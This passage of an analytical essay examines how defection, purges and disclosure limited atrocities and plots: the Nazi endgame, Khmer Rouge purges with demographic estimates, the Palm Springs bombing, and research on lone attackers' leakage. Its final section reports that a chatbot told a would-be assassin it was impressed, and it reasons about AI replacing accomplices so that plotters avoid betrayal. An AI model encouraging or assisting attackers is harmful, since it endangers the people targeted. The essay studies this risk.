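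That leaves who the victims were as the most likely explanation, though sympathy for fellow Germans was not universal. In the last months of the war, a travelling court-martial hanged a 60-year-old farmer for making sarcastic remarks to the local militia. A Nazi leader in Heilbronn saw white flags on several houses and ordered his men to shoot everyone in the street. Unlike these killings, the destruction order threatened the future of the people who had to carry it out, since an official who blew up the waterworks would have had no water himself.

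The two tasks also differed in ways unrelated to sympathy. A bridge stayed up if the people responsible for destroying it did nothing, but a policeman who stood aside at Józefów saved nobody, because another man would shoot. Those who spared factories in April 1945 could say they were following instructions from Speer, a minister, which let them disobey Hitler without openly rebelling. Trapp had excused individuals, but he still passed on the order to kill and told his men that it came from above. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

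Nazi Germany came closer than any other modern state to testing whether people will help destroy their own society when their leader orders it. Germans' reluctance to do so is somewhat encouraging. A plan for human extinction that needed thousands of informed people to act against their own families would probably meet much more obstruction than the murder of outsiders did. But such reluctance would protect nobody if a few devoted specialists could carry out the plan, or if the people doing the work did not understand its purpose. It would also be weaker if they expected to survive, as members of R.I.S.E. and Aum did.

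### Fighting on without belief

Germans did obey Hitler by continuing to fight, which was ruinous for them. By then, this had little to do with faith in him. Among soldiers whom the Western Allies captured and questioned, the share who still professed faith in Hitler fell from 62 percent in January 1945 to 21 percent at the end of March, five weeks before the war in Europe ended. Prisoners had a reason to tell their captors that they had lost faith, but they had the same reason in January, so the fall is probably real.

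Kershaw gives several explanations. The regime was terrorising its own population, and people in the east feared the Red Army with good reason. The National's *The End* emphasises his view that terror alone is not a sufficient explanation, since German soldiers also fought hard in the west, where they could expect much better treatment if captured. Many officers felt bound by their personal oath to Hitler. Civil servants went on with their work. In February 1945 the finance minister was still proposing higher taxes on water, gas and electricity, arguing that nobody could object because much of the population had not had a regular supply for months.

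Shared guilt helped hold the leadership together, as it did in Aum, because men who had taken part in the crimes had little to hope for from peace. Himmler had gathered senior officials and generals and told them explicitly about the extermination of the Jews, so that none of them could later claim ignorance.

Germany also had no institution that could remove Hitler. Italy's Fascist Grand Council had deposed Mussolini in 1943, but the German cabinet had not met for years, and Hitler was head of state, government, party and armed forces. A group of officers tried to kill him with a bomb in July 1944. Most senior commanders had refused to join them, and the purge that followed left only unquestioningly loyal officers in their posts. According to Times Higher Education's *The End*, anyone in the leadership who still had doubts either kept quiet or spoke up and lost his job.

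The regime fell only when the Allies invaded. By the time Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, Soviet troops were in Berlin and had met the Americans on the Elbe. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had tried to prepare a guerrilla movement called Werwolf to harass the occupiers, but hardly anyone fought for it. Many Germans had stopped believing in the regime months earlier, and once Hitler was dead and the Allies were in control, they no longer had to hide it.

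## The Khmer Rouge: a regime that killed its own members while the death toll rose

Like the Nazis, the Khmer Rouge lost power only when a foreign army invaded. By then its leaders had killed thousands of their own officials and soldiers as supposed traitors, and part of the army had mutinied. Even so, roughly 1.5 to 2 million people died in less than four years, out of a population of about 8 million when the Khmer Rouge took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975.

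Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, formally the Communist Party of Kampuchea. It renamed the country Democratic Kampuchea, emptied the cities and forced people to work on farms, dams and canals. Its leaders used the name Angkar, "the organisation", and did not publicly admit that the party existed until September 1977.

### How demographers reach the toll

Nobody kept national records of deaths, and Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998. Demographers therefore estimate how many people were alive when the regime began and ended, and calculate how many are missing:

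excess deaths = population in April 1975 − population in January 1979 + births − expected deaths + net immigration

Expected deaths are those that would have occurred if the Khmer Rouge had never taken power. Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, gives a simple version of the calculation. He starts with 7.89 million people, leaving out about 150,000 ethnic Vietnamese whom the regime soon expelled. He assumes that births would have exceeded ordinary deaths by 1 percent a year, so the expected population in January 1979 was 8.21 million. The actual population was about 6.36 million, so about 1.85 million people are missing. Adding up separate estimates for each ethnic and regional group gives 1.67 million.

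Those two results are close, but every input is uncertain. In *The boundaries of genocide*, Heuveline (2015) varied 47 of the inputs at random and ran the calculation 10,000 times. The median was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 percent of the population at risk, and 95 percent of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.76 million. Experts for the tribunal that later tried the surviving leaders estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million, as O'Toole reports in *KRT releases demographic survey results* (2010).

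Demographers can also estimate how many of the dead were victims of violence. Hunger and disease kill mainly small children, the old and the sick, so a large number of missing young men suggests violence. Heuveline compared the ages and sexes of the missing with the pattern that natural causes would produce, and estimated a median of 1.09 million violent deaths, with a plausible range of about 730,000 to 1.46 million. More than 80 percent of the victims were male. The estimate includes people who died in battle as well as those the regime executed.

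### Suspicion of the party's own veterans

At first the Khmer Rouge mostly killed officials and soldiers of the government it had defeated. According to Radio Free Asia's *The Killing Machine* (2006), its leaders began turning on their own followers in late 1975, accusing veteran party members of spying for the United States, Vietnam or the Soviet Union. By October 1975 they had opened a prison in Phnom Penh, code-named S-21, mainly for party members and soldiers whose loyalty they doubted.

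The party's leaders had some reason to worry about rivals. In 1976 the party divided the country into six zones, each under a secretary with his own troops and followers. The Eastern Zone, on the Vietnamese border, worried Pol Pot most. USF Libraries' *Massacres in the Eastern Zone of Cambodia* describes its secretary, Sao Phim, as the man who would probably have led the party if Pol Pot had not. The zone's officials were also more practical than most. They built successful irrigation schemes from designs that predated the revolution, while leaders elsewhere tended to reject experts who were not revolutionaries.

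Long service in the Cambodian communist party, normally evidence of loyalty, became a reason for suspicion. Pol Pot's circle wanted to erase the history of Vietnamese communists guiding the party in its early years, so in March 1976 they moved its official founding date from 1951 to 1960. *A History of Democratic Kampuchea 1975-1979*, a textbook from the Documentation Center of Cambodia, adds that they no longer counted anyone who had joined before 1960 as a member.

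The regime soon began detaining its own senior members. Koy Thuon, who had run the Northern Zone, was under house arrest by mid-1976. That September the regime arrested Ney Saran, secretary of the Northeast Zone, for allegedly plotting a coup with "CIA agents" and "Vietnamese sympathizers", according to the Phnom Penh Post.

The party suspected more people when harvests failed. Its four-year plan set rice targets that nobody could meet, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that failing in one's duty to Angkar counted as treason. An official with a poor harvest could admit it and risk arrest, or hand over rice that his own workers needed to eat. Fear of the purges may therefore have worsened the famine, though nobody has measured by how much.

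### Confessions that named new suspects

By early 1977 the search for hidden traitors was the regime's main activity, according to DC-Cam. Torture at S-21 supplied names for this search. Prisoners had to write an account of their lives, confess to treason and list their accomplices. Some listed more than a hundred friends, colleagues and acquaintances, and the regime often called these people in for interrogation too.

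*S-21 Security Centre*, an extract from an indictment by the tribunal, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), alleges that interrogators rejected any confession that did not name another traitor. Koy Thuon entered S-21 in January 1977 and described his "traitorous network". Of the 360 people from his old zone who entered S-21 over the whole period, more than 80 arrived the next month, and his confession had named some of them.

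Suppose each prisoner names 20 people and the leaders arrest one in ten of them. Each arrest then leads to two more, and after ten rounds the first arrest has led to 2,046 others. If the leaders arrest only one in 25, each arrest leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the chain ends after about four further arrests on average. These numbers are invented, but they show that the size of a purge depends heavily on what share of the accused the leaders choose to arrest.

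At S-21, the top leaders made that choice. According to the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018), Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea, read confessions, ordered changes to them and helped decide whom to arrest. A leader who believed every confession would have seen a conspiracy that grew with each arrest, but Nuon Chea's changes suggest that he also used confessions to justify decisions he had already made.

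The indictment lists at least 12,273 prisoners at S-21. Of these, 5,609 had been soldiers and 4,371 party officials, together about four-fifths of the total. Another 876 were held because of a relative, and 156 had worked at the prison. One estimate, in the Phnom Penh Post's *The 'poisonous hill' that was Toul Sleng*, puts the number of prisoners at 154 in 1975, 2,250 in 1976, 2,330 in 1977 and 5,765 in 1978. These yearly figures are rough because some records have disappeared and the surviving lists stop in June 1978.

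Nearly all the prisoners died. The judges found that the regime executed at least 11,742 of them. *More than 200 survived S21 prison* (Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, 2011) reports that researchers found 202 survivors, 179 of whom the regime had released before it fell, so the popular claim that only seven people survived is wrong.

These arrests weakened the incentive for loyalty that Berman and Laitin's club model describes, because an official whose former superior had been sent to S-21 could expect to appear on a list however well he had served. A summons to a meeting in Phnom Penh might be a trap, since the regime often used such invitations to make arrests quietly. Fleeing would look like proof of the plot and endanger everyone who had worked with him.

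The same fear kept others obedient. Khiev Cheh, a guard at S-21, lost two friends who had made mistakes and was then arrested for knowing them. He told DC-Cam, "We could not trust anyone, even our close friends." Conspirators against Pol Pot would have needed to trust one another, and S-21 made that very dangerous.

### The attack on the Eastern Zone

The worst purge began in May 1978, when Pol Pot sent regular troops and forces from two other zones into the Eastern Zone. Kiernan, in *Rebel revolutionaries*, writes that they killed most of the Eastern Zone's party leaders within a week. Sao Phim killed himself in May or June. Of the 1,165 easterners who entered S-21 in the whole period, nearly 500 entered in June.

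Some of the zone's officers mutinied, led by Chea Sim and Heng Samrin. Kiernan's book *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia* argues that the easterners had at first been a largely loyal opposition, and that some didn't even know they were in opposition. He describes the mutiny as a response to the repression, which would mean that Pol Pot caused the rebellion he was trying to prevent.

Kiernan interviewed both leaders of the mutiny, and they had an obvious interest in presenting themselves as reluctant rebels. They had also served the regime for three years. When Cham Muslims in the Eastern Zone rebelled in 1975 against restrictions on their religion, party forces dispersed their communities. The tribunal counted Sao Phim among the leaders who shared the party's criminal purpose. The mutineers turned against Pol Pot when he began killing them, so their mutiny is little evidence of whether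 they had objected to the earlier killing.

The purge soon spread beyond the party to the east's civilian population of about 1.7 million. Pol Pot's circle had decided that the people there had "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". Kiernan estimates that the troops killed more than 100,000 of them by December 1978, and possibly as many as 250,000. The killing in the Eastern Zone came before the defections, unlike at Jonestown.

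### How much the purges added to the toll

The purges account for a minority of the deaths that anyone has been able to attribute to a cause.

| Deaths, 1975–79 | Estimate | Share of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation, disease and overwork | About 800,000 | 43% |
| Violence of all kinds | About 1.09 million | 57% |
| Executions of S-21 prisoners | At least 11,742 | 0.6% |
| Massacres in the Eastern Zone, 1978 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 5–13% |
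| Cham, from all causes | About 90,000 | 5% |

The rows overlap because the violent deaths include the executions and massacres, and the Cham deaths include every cause. S-21 and the Eastern Zone together account for 6 to 14 percent of all deaths. Most of the eastern victims were civilians, so this figure includes far more than the killing of party members. But it leaves out purges in other zones, where the regime ran nearly 200 prisons, so the purges' true share of deaths is higher.

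Nobody can say how much higher. Researchers for the Documentation Center estimated that the mass graves they had mapped by 1999 held about 1.1 million victims of execution. Kiernan objects that nobody had exhumed all the graves, counted the bodies or established how they died, and that people also dug graves for those who starved. Heuveline's *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* (2001) reports that most analysts attribute between a third and a half of the excess deaths to execution. These estimates don't distinguish purged officials from other people who were executed, such as villagers who stole food.

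Minorities were more likely to die than the Khmer majority. O'Toole gives death rates of 36 percent for the Cham, nearly 100 percent for the Vietnamese still in the country and 18.7 percent for the Khmer. Kiernan puts the Cham population in 1975 at about 250,000. At the Khmer death rate, about 47,000 of them would have died, so persecution seems to have killed roughly 43,000 more. The regime expelled most Vietnamese in 1975 and 1976 and began systematically killing the rest in 1977.

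The timing also suggests that mass death did not depend on the party losing cohesion. The regime's population figures fell from 7.74 million in March 1976 to 7.33 million that August, before most of the purges. One figure was public and the other confidential, so they may not be comparable. But food was already scarce in 1976, when the regime fed its troops first and exported some rice to pay for weapons. Leaders who still trusted one another had agreed on the policies that starved people. The purges later added many deaths to a toll that would have been enormous without them.

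### A stronger leader and a weaker state

The party purges left nobody inside Cambodia in a position to remove Pol Pot. The regime arrested the secretaries of the Western and Northwestern zones in the first half of 1978, and Vorn Vet, a deputy prime minister, that November. The surviving zone leaders, chiefly Ta Mok and Ke Pauk, had helped Pol Pot against the others.

His army suffered, however. Soldiers were the largest group of prisoners at S-21. Other soldiers, from the Eastern Zone or from divisions whose commanders had come under suspicion, had to break rocks at an airfield construction site for "re-education". The regime was wasting experienced troops during a war with Vietnam, and it had wrecked its party organisation in the region a Vietnamese invasion was most likely to cross.

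The Soviet Great Terror of 1937–38 did not bring down the government that carried it out. Chandler's *Voices from S-21* draws parallels between the Khmer Rouge executions and the Moscow show trials, in which old communists confessed to fantastic plots. Soviet police executed about 680,000 people, many of whom had never belonged to the party. Joseph Stalin halted the mass arrests in November 1938 and later had the police chief who had run them shot. The terror removed possible rivals, but also many experienced officers whom the army needed when Germany invaded in 1941. The Soviet Union survived the invasion, and Stalin stayed in power. Purges can weaken a regime, strengthen its leader's hold on power, or do both. The Soviet Union had about twenty times as many people as Cambodia and more than two years to recover before the invasion, whereas Pol Pot was still purging when Vietnamese troops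 arrived.

### The defectors and the Vietnamese army

Hun Sen, a young commander in the Eastern Zone, fled to Vietnam in 1977. Heng Samrin and Chea Sim followed after the mutiny failed to protect the zone. In December 1978 Vietnam presented a Cambodian "salvation front" led by Heng Samrin, and the Vietnamese army invaded later that month. The Khmer Rouge abandoned Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979.

Vietnam had its own reasons to fight. Cambodian troops had been raiding its territory, and in April 1978 they killed almost 3,000 civilians at Ba Chuc, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Whatever happened to Vietnam’s forgotten veterans*. Refugees had been describing the regime's atrocities for years, but no government had sent troops to stop them. In December 1977, five months before the attack on the Eastern Zone, Vietnam's army had also pushed into Cambodia successfully and then withdrawn. It probably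 could have defeated the Khmer Rouge without the purges or the defectors.

The rebels had not stopped the killing on their own. Tens of thousands of easterners died after the mutiny began, and the staff of the S-21 prison were still carrying out orders when the regime had only days left. The prison's commander, known as Duch, said that Nuon Chea ordered him on 2 or 3 January to kill all the remaining prisoners, and that about 200 died.

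The defectors mainly supplied a government. Heng Samrin became head of state, and Hun Sen became foreign minister, then prime minister in 1985. Without Cambodian partners, Vietnam would have had more trouble running the country and might have been less willing to stay. The defectors may therefore have helped keep the Khmer Rouge out of power, even if they contributed little to its defeat.

The invasion also didn't end the dying at once. People left their crops to search for their families or return home, and there was a drought. The highest estimates of deaths in the 1979 famine are around 500,000, though Heuveline notes that other researchers consider them much too high.

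### The insurgency and its break-up

The Khmer Rouge retreated to the mountains of the north and northwest and fought on for almost twenty years, with weapons from China and refuge along the Thai border. It had lost the state and most of the people it had ruled, but the leaders who had survived the purges stayed together. They faced a common enemy, and for a long time none of them could expect to be safe if they defected.

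That changed in the 1990s. Foreign support ended, and the Cambodian government began offering amnesties and letting commanders keep control of their districts. Ieng Sary, the former foreign minister, defected in 1996 and took thousands of fighters with him. Khieu Samphan, the regime's former head of state, followed in 1998. The terms made leaving much more attractive than it had been in 1977, when an official's best hope was to reach the border before anyone named him.

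Pol Pot answered the defections with another purge. In 1997 he had Son Sen, his former defence minister, killed on suspicion of dealing with the government. Ta Mok, who had helped carry out the earlier purges, had reason to fear he was next. He turned his troops on Pol Pot and arrested him. Pol Pot died in custody the following year.

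## Attackers who act alone: the Palm Springs bombing and the evidence on wavering and disclosure

One of Pol Pot's own commanders overthrew him, which can't happen to an attacker who has no followers. On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian who thought that life should not exist, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and detonated it. The explosion killed only Bartkus, injured four other people and wrecked the clinic, which was closed that day. He belonged to no organisation, although prosecutors said he had one helper.

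### Bartkus and his helper

Bartkus left a website and a 30-minute recording to explain himself. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes him as saying he was angry to exist and that nobody had got his consent. He hoped his philosophy would win, so that people could begin "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". He chose a fertility clinic because he saw in vitro fertilisation as the epitome of "pro-life ideology".

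Bartkus seems to have understood that one bomb could not bring extinction any closer. According to Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025), he said he wanted "to get people's attention" and complained that social media companies were censoring his views.

He did much of the work himself. Police sources described him as a skilled maker of explosive devices who had built rockets for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). Investigators found that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

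The helper was Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Park sent Bartkus chemicals for making explosives in January 2025, then stayed with him for two weeks while they ran "experiments" in a garage. He allegedly paid for another shipment days before the attack and flew to Europe four days after it. Poland deported him, and American authorities arrested him when he landed in New York.

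Park died in a Los Angeles federal jail on 24 June while awaiting trial, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*. So no court tested the allegations or established how much he knew about the plan to attack the clinic.

An FBI official called the two men "equal, mutual like-minded individuals". If that is right, Bartkus was a lone attacker only in the broad sense that no group directed him. He would not count as a lone wolf under a test like START's, which excludes anyone who deals face to face with a comrade.

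Park had been looking for allies for years. According to court papers described in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025), he wrote about recruiting people on an antinatalist forum in 2016. In March 2025 he tried to find others near him for protests or meetings, but nobody replied publicly. Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument predicts this shortage of recruits, but it did not prevent the bombing, which needed two people at most.

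Park apparently never reported Bartkus, unlike the recruits who exposed R.I.S.E. Those recruits were newcomers who suddenly learned what they had joined, whereas Park's relatives remembered him making pro-mortalist statements since high school. His silence is only weak evidence of unusual loyalty. If a helper had a 5 percent chance of informing each year, the rate used earlier for illustration, the chance over the four months between the first shipments and the attack would be less than 2 percent.

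Bartkus's relatives also knew about the experiments but raised no concerns with officials. Given his history with rockets, the experiments may not have seemed new to them. No police agency was tracking either man.

Grief may have affected when Bartkus attacked. His closest friend died in April, and he wrote that losing her was too much when he related to nobody else. But he and Park had begun their experiments more than two months earlier, so her death can't explain why he started.

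### Antinatalists, efilists and their reaction

*Antinatalism* holds that creating any new being capable of feeling is morally wrong. Its best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues that everyone who is born will suffer harm, while someone who never exists cannot miss anything. This argument against starting lives does not imply that anyone should end them. Benatar responded to the bombing in an article for *The Philosophical Salon*, writing that death is a serious harm and that killing people violates their right to decide whether their own lives are worth continuing. He also opposes legal restrictions on having children.

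*Pro-mortalism* holds that it is better to die sooner than later. Writers disagree about whether it permits killing. Pozzoli says that pro-mortalists oppose harming others, while Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, also counts people who would accept involuntary deaths as pro-mortalists. *Efilism*, from "life" spelled backwards, holds that exterminating all conscious life, including animals, would be good. Bartkus used "pro-mortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably.

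Efilists think suffering matters so much that ending life is a duty, so they are not nihilists, who think nothing matters morally. Efilism is another doctrine with a beneficiary, since its adherents can believe they are sparing countless future beings from pain. Unlike followers of R.I.S.E. or Aum, they are not promised a place among the survivors. Their view is close to strong negative utilitarianism, which Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any violent group. Two men working in a garage are hardly a group, but Bartkus showed that someone could kill himself for such a view.

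Public reaction from people who shared some of his beliefs was mostly hostile. Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic* quotes a moderator of several antinatalist forums who called the bombing "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting". Reddit closed its efilism forum within hours. The forum had banned violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects its moderators did so partly to avoid trouble with Reddit.

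Gary Mosher, the YouTuber who coined the word "efilism" and calls himself Inmendham, called the attack stupid and pointless. He told the Long Beach Post that he did not encourage violence, but the newspaper found an older video in which he said that the "end game" would require "some unpleasant activity". After the bombing he complained that Bartkus had put "the entire subject in jeopardy". Like the al-Qaeda leaders who objected to the September 11 plot, he seems to have objected at least partly for strategic reasons.

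None of this could have stopped Bartkus. Mosher had followers but no members, so he couldn't order Bartkus to wait or expel him, and the condemnations came after the explosion. Bartkus seems to have got some of what a group would have given him from strangers instead. Pozzoli describes how Bartkus addressed an imagined audience of supporters and opponents, copied the question-and-answer format of earlier attackers' manifestos, and claimed the gunman who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 as a predecessor.

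### How often other people know

Most studies find that people who plan attacks alone reveal something beforehand. In the best-known study, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarises the results of that study and two later ones. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2016) reports a lower figure for such disclosure.

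| Study | What other people knew or heard | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | Commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | Intention to take part in terrorism (family and friends) | 64% |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | Details of the preparation | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |
| Meloy and Gill | Leakage | 85% |
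| RUSI | Extreme views or intention to act | 46% |

RUSI's figure is the lowest even though its definition of leakage is broad, and a broader definition should produce a higher figure. The gap may have more to do with what information researchers could get. A remark to a cousin may appear in a police file but never reach a newspaper, so studies that rely on press reports will probably miss many disclosures.

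The samples could also make leakage look more common than it is. Some of the people in them never attacked, and police may have caught them because they talked. Someone who told nobody and then gave up would not appear in any of the studies.

Views are also a much less useful clue than plans. Bartkus posted about his beliefs and allegedly shared his experiments with a like-minded man, which seems to be a common pattern. Rose and Morrison studied court records on 31 people in the United States inspired by the Islamic State. They mostly expressed their support publicly, in writing and online, but tended to reveal intentions and details in conversation with people they took for fellow sympathisers. Some of those listeners were undercover FBI agents, which helps explain why the speakers ended up in court. A real sympathiser would have been much less likely to report them.

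The audience also varies with ideology. In RUSI's data, religiously inspired and right-wing attackers were about equally likely to leak, but friends or family received 45 percent of the leakage from religious attackers and only 18 percent from right-wing ones. A parent may be better able to identify and locate the speaker than a stranger online, who may not know his name.

As with betrayal inside a group, a disclosure prevents an attack only if someone acts on it. Suppose that family or friends know of the intention in 64 percent of cases, that they report it a third of the time, and that the police stop half of the attacks they hear about. Disclosure to family or friends would then prevent about 11 percent of attacks. The rates for reporting and police success are invented, but disclosure can be common and still prevent few attacks.

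The 2024 attack in Southport, England, shows how the last step can fail. A teenager stabbed 11 children and two adults at a dance class, and three girls died. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a 2025 review, notes that he had already been referred to government prevention programmes three times for worrying and violent behaviour.

A warning can also come too late. Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, announced on social media that he was "going in" only minutes before he began shooting. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found 72 percent of the warning signs on a standard checklist in his case, but that assessment was made after the attack, when he was known to be a murderer. Many people who show several of these signs will never hurt anyone, and police can't investigate them all.

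School plots offer more encouraging evidence. A 2021 US Secret Service study of 67 averted school attacks found that friends and classmates were the people most likely to notice plotters talking about their plans. A teenager sees the same people every day, and schools can give pupils a simple way to report a threat. But the study covered only averted plots, so it can't show how often classmates hear about a plan and say nothing. An adult who lives alone may also have nobody so well placed to notice.

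### Doubt without comrades

A lone attacker can lose his nerve as easily as a member of a group can, and he can postpone or abandon the attack without explaining himself. When Mushabib al-Hamlan backed out of the September 11 plot, Ahmed al-Nami reminded him of his oath. A lone attacker has no accomplice to do that, or to fly a long way to persuade him to continue. Acting alone may therefore make it easier for an attacker to back out.

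If people working alone each had a 5 percent chance of giving up every month, about 54 percent would still be working after one year and 5 percent after five years. After 17 years, only about one in 35,000 would be left. But Ted Kaczynski kept going for 17 years, so people must differ enormously in how easily they give up. Only the most stubborn would persist with a project that takes years, but someone whose rage lasts a few days could still carry out a plan that takes a weekend.

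Kaczynski was a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. He stopped for about six years after a witness saw him in 1987, then started again. He seems to have stopped more from fear of arrest than from doubt about his cause.

The FBI spent most of those years looking for him without learning his name. In 1995 he persuaded newspapers to publish his long essay against industrial society by promising to stop the bombings in return. His brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing. David went to the FBI through a lawyer and supplied old letters, which investigators compared with the essay, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. The identification depended on Kaczynski's wish for readers and on a relative who knew how he wrote,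 rather than on a confidant revealing a plan, since David had not known about the bombs.

Bruce Ivins had far more people around him. He was a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, and the FBI concluded that he alone had posted the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. He kept working among his colleagues for almost seven years and even assisted the investigation. In July 2008 he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers, and a counsellor reported him. He killed himself later that month, before prosecutors could charge him. Some doubt remains about the case against him, because a National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

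If the FBI was right about Ivins, the man who sent the letters was hardly isolated physically. He had colleagues, a family and therapists, yet none of them stopped him. Ordinary contact with other people offers little protection if they don't recognize the warning signs.

Kaczynski and Ivins had unusual skills and plenty of time, and together they killed eight people. Such attackers could kill more than that, since Kaczynski mostly aimed at particular people and some of the 2001 anthrax letters included advice to take an antibiotic. But neither man was trying to kill everyone, and their cases don't show that a skilled individual could come close to doing so.

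The evidence on leakage may also be too reassuring about people who do want to kill everyone. Bartkus wanted to publicise efilism, and Kaczynski wanted people to read his essay. Someone who expected to kill everyone would have no readers afterwards, and so less reason to write a manifesto or set up a camera. He might still confide in someone out of loneliness or pride. There are too few known cases to tell whether such people are less likely to disclose their plans.

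### How many people want everyone dead

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future in which more people genuinely want humanity to go extinct. People first commit atrocities in simulated worlds for entertainment and compete to shock one another. Jokes about killing everyone become normal, and some people begin to mean them. Their motives include revenge for past evils, a wish to let AI replace a flawed species, a wish to end suffering, and the feeling of power from dominating others. Small groups then rehearse their attacks in the simulations until they have removed the points at which such plans usually fail.

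The paper offers this as one possible story and gives no data on whether such wishes are spreading. Its historical example of people who openly favour extinction is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which rejects violence. The motives are plausible, and Bartkus plainly had one of them. But the argument depends on people moving from a joke or a game to a sincere wish and then to a plot, and most people who enjoy violent fiction never take even the first step.

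Nobody seems to have measured how many people hold omnicidal wishes, and the available figures for efilism alone differ widely. Truthdig puts the number of efilists at perhaps a few hundred, while The Independent reports that Reddit's efilism forum had more than 12,000 members. Joining a forum requires no commitment, and members may include opponents and people who are merely curious. The antinatalism forum had over 230,000 members, but most antinatalists reject violence, so that figure doesn't help estimate how many people hold omnicidal wishes. The number of believers matters for judging the danger, because one bomber among 300 would be an alarming rate, 40 times higher than one among 12,000.

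Baumgartner sees the Palm Springs bombing as part of a troubling pattern of misanthropic attacks, which American officials have begun to call "nihilistic violent extremism". Akil Davis of the FBI said the bombing was the first violence his agency had seen from the antinatalist movement. But a first attack is weak evidence of growth. The new label also covers very different people, including school shooters who admire earlier killers and members of online networks that exploit children. As police start using it, recorded cases will rise even if the number of people who want humanity dead stays the same.

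Such wishes are not new either. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) notes that Eric Harris, one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, had written in his diary that he wanted to kill mankind. It also discusses research on British voters that suggests extreme views may spread when people feel threatened. If so, more people could come to wish for the end of the world in a frightening decade, though voting for an extreme party is very different from wanting everyone dead.

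A survey is the obvious way to find out how many people want to kill everyone, and *The Base Rate Study* offers a model. It asked 2,108 members of the general population about risk factors for violent extremism and compared their answers with information about lone-actor terrorists. A survey of that size would be too small to rule out a rare wish. Even if all 2,108 people said they would not press a button that killed everyone, the true share who would press it could be as high as about 0.14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. That would be about 11 million of the world's eight billion people. Joke answers could also make the share look too high. If only 1 percent of the sample said yes as a joke, there would be 21 false positives.

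Asking the same questions every few years would be more useful than running one large survey, because a steady share of joke answers would distort the trend less than it would distort a single estimate. The questions would have to distinguish between passing thoughts, settled wishes and actual preparation. To test Critch and Tsimerman's story, researchers would need to follow people who enjoy simulated atrocities and see whether they become more likely than similar people to want real ones. They could also search decades of court records and manifestos and count the attackers who wanted humanity to end, using one definition throughout.

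Even a large increase might not matter much if the people involved could do little. FJehn describes a 2020 model by Sandberg and Nelson in which a would-be mass killer must get past a series of obstacles, each harder for someone with fewer resources. Weak actors are more numerous, but in the model the few powerful ones account for more of the risk because they are more likely to overcome every obstacle. Sandberg and Nelson acknowledge that this could change if technology made the obstacles much easier. The number of isolated people who want everyone dead would then matter far more.

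## AI in place of accomplices

Guy Bartkus used an AI chat program to research explosives. Daniel Park allegedly gave him physical help that the program could not, by sending him chemicals and spending two weeks in his garage. But Park could also have changed his mind and called the police. If AI did more of an accomplice's work, an attacker might get the help without the risk of being reported by an accomplice.

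Accomplices in the earlier cases supplied knowledge, labour, money and encouragement. AI can replace some of these much better than others.

| What accomplices supply | An earlier example | How well AI can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Masami Tsuchiya's chemistry in Aum Shinrikyo | Well if it can be written down, less well if it is a skill of the hands |
| Labour | The 100 or so people who helped build or run Aum's largest chemical plant | Well at a computer, hardly at all in a workshop |
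| Money | The savings that Aum's monks and nuns handed over | Only indirectly, by making a project cheaper |
| Encouragement | Ramzi Binalshibh urging Ziad Jarrah to stay in the September 11 plot | Possibly well |

A chatbot has already encouraged one would-be killer. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Chail was planning the attack before he used the app, so the chatbot may have only strengthened his resolve.

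Accomplices can also doubt the plan, refuse to take part or betray it. Family ties and fear of prison can lead people to do so, but they don't affect software. With a 5 percent yearly risk of betrayal per person, the survival formula used earlier gives a project that needs twelve people for three years a 16 percent chance of staying secret. If AI did the work of nine of them, the chance would rise to 63 percent, and if it also halved the time needed, to 79 percent. These figures assume that the AI adds no risk of its own, which depends on whether it refuses and on who can see the conversations.

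### Whether dangerous technology needs a team

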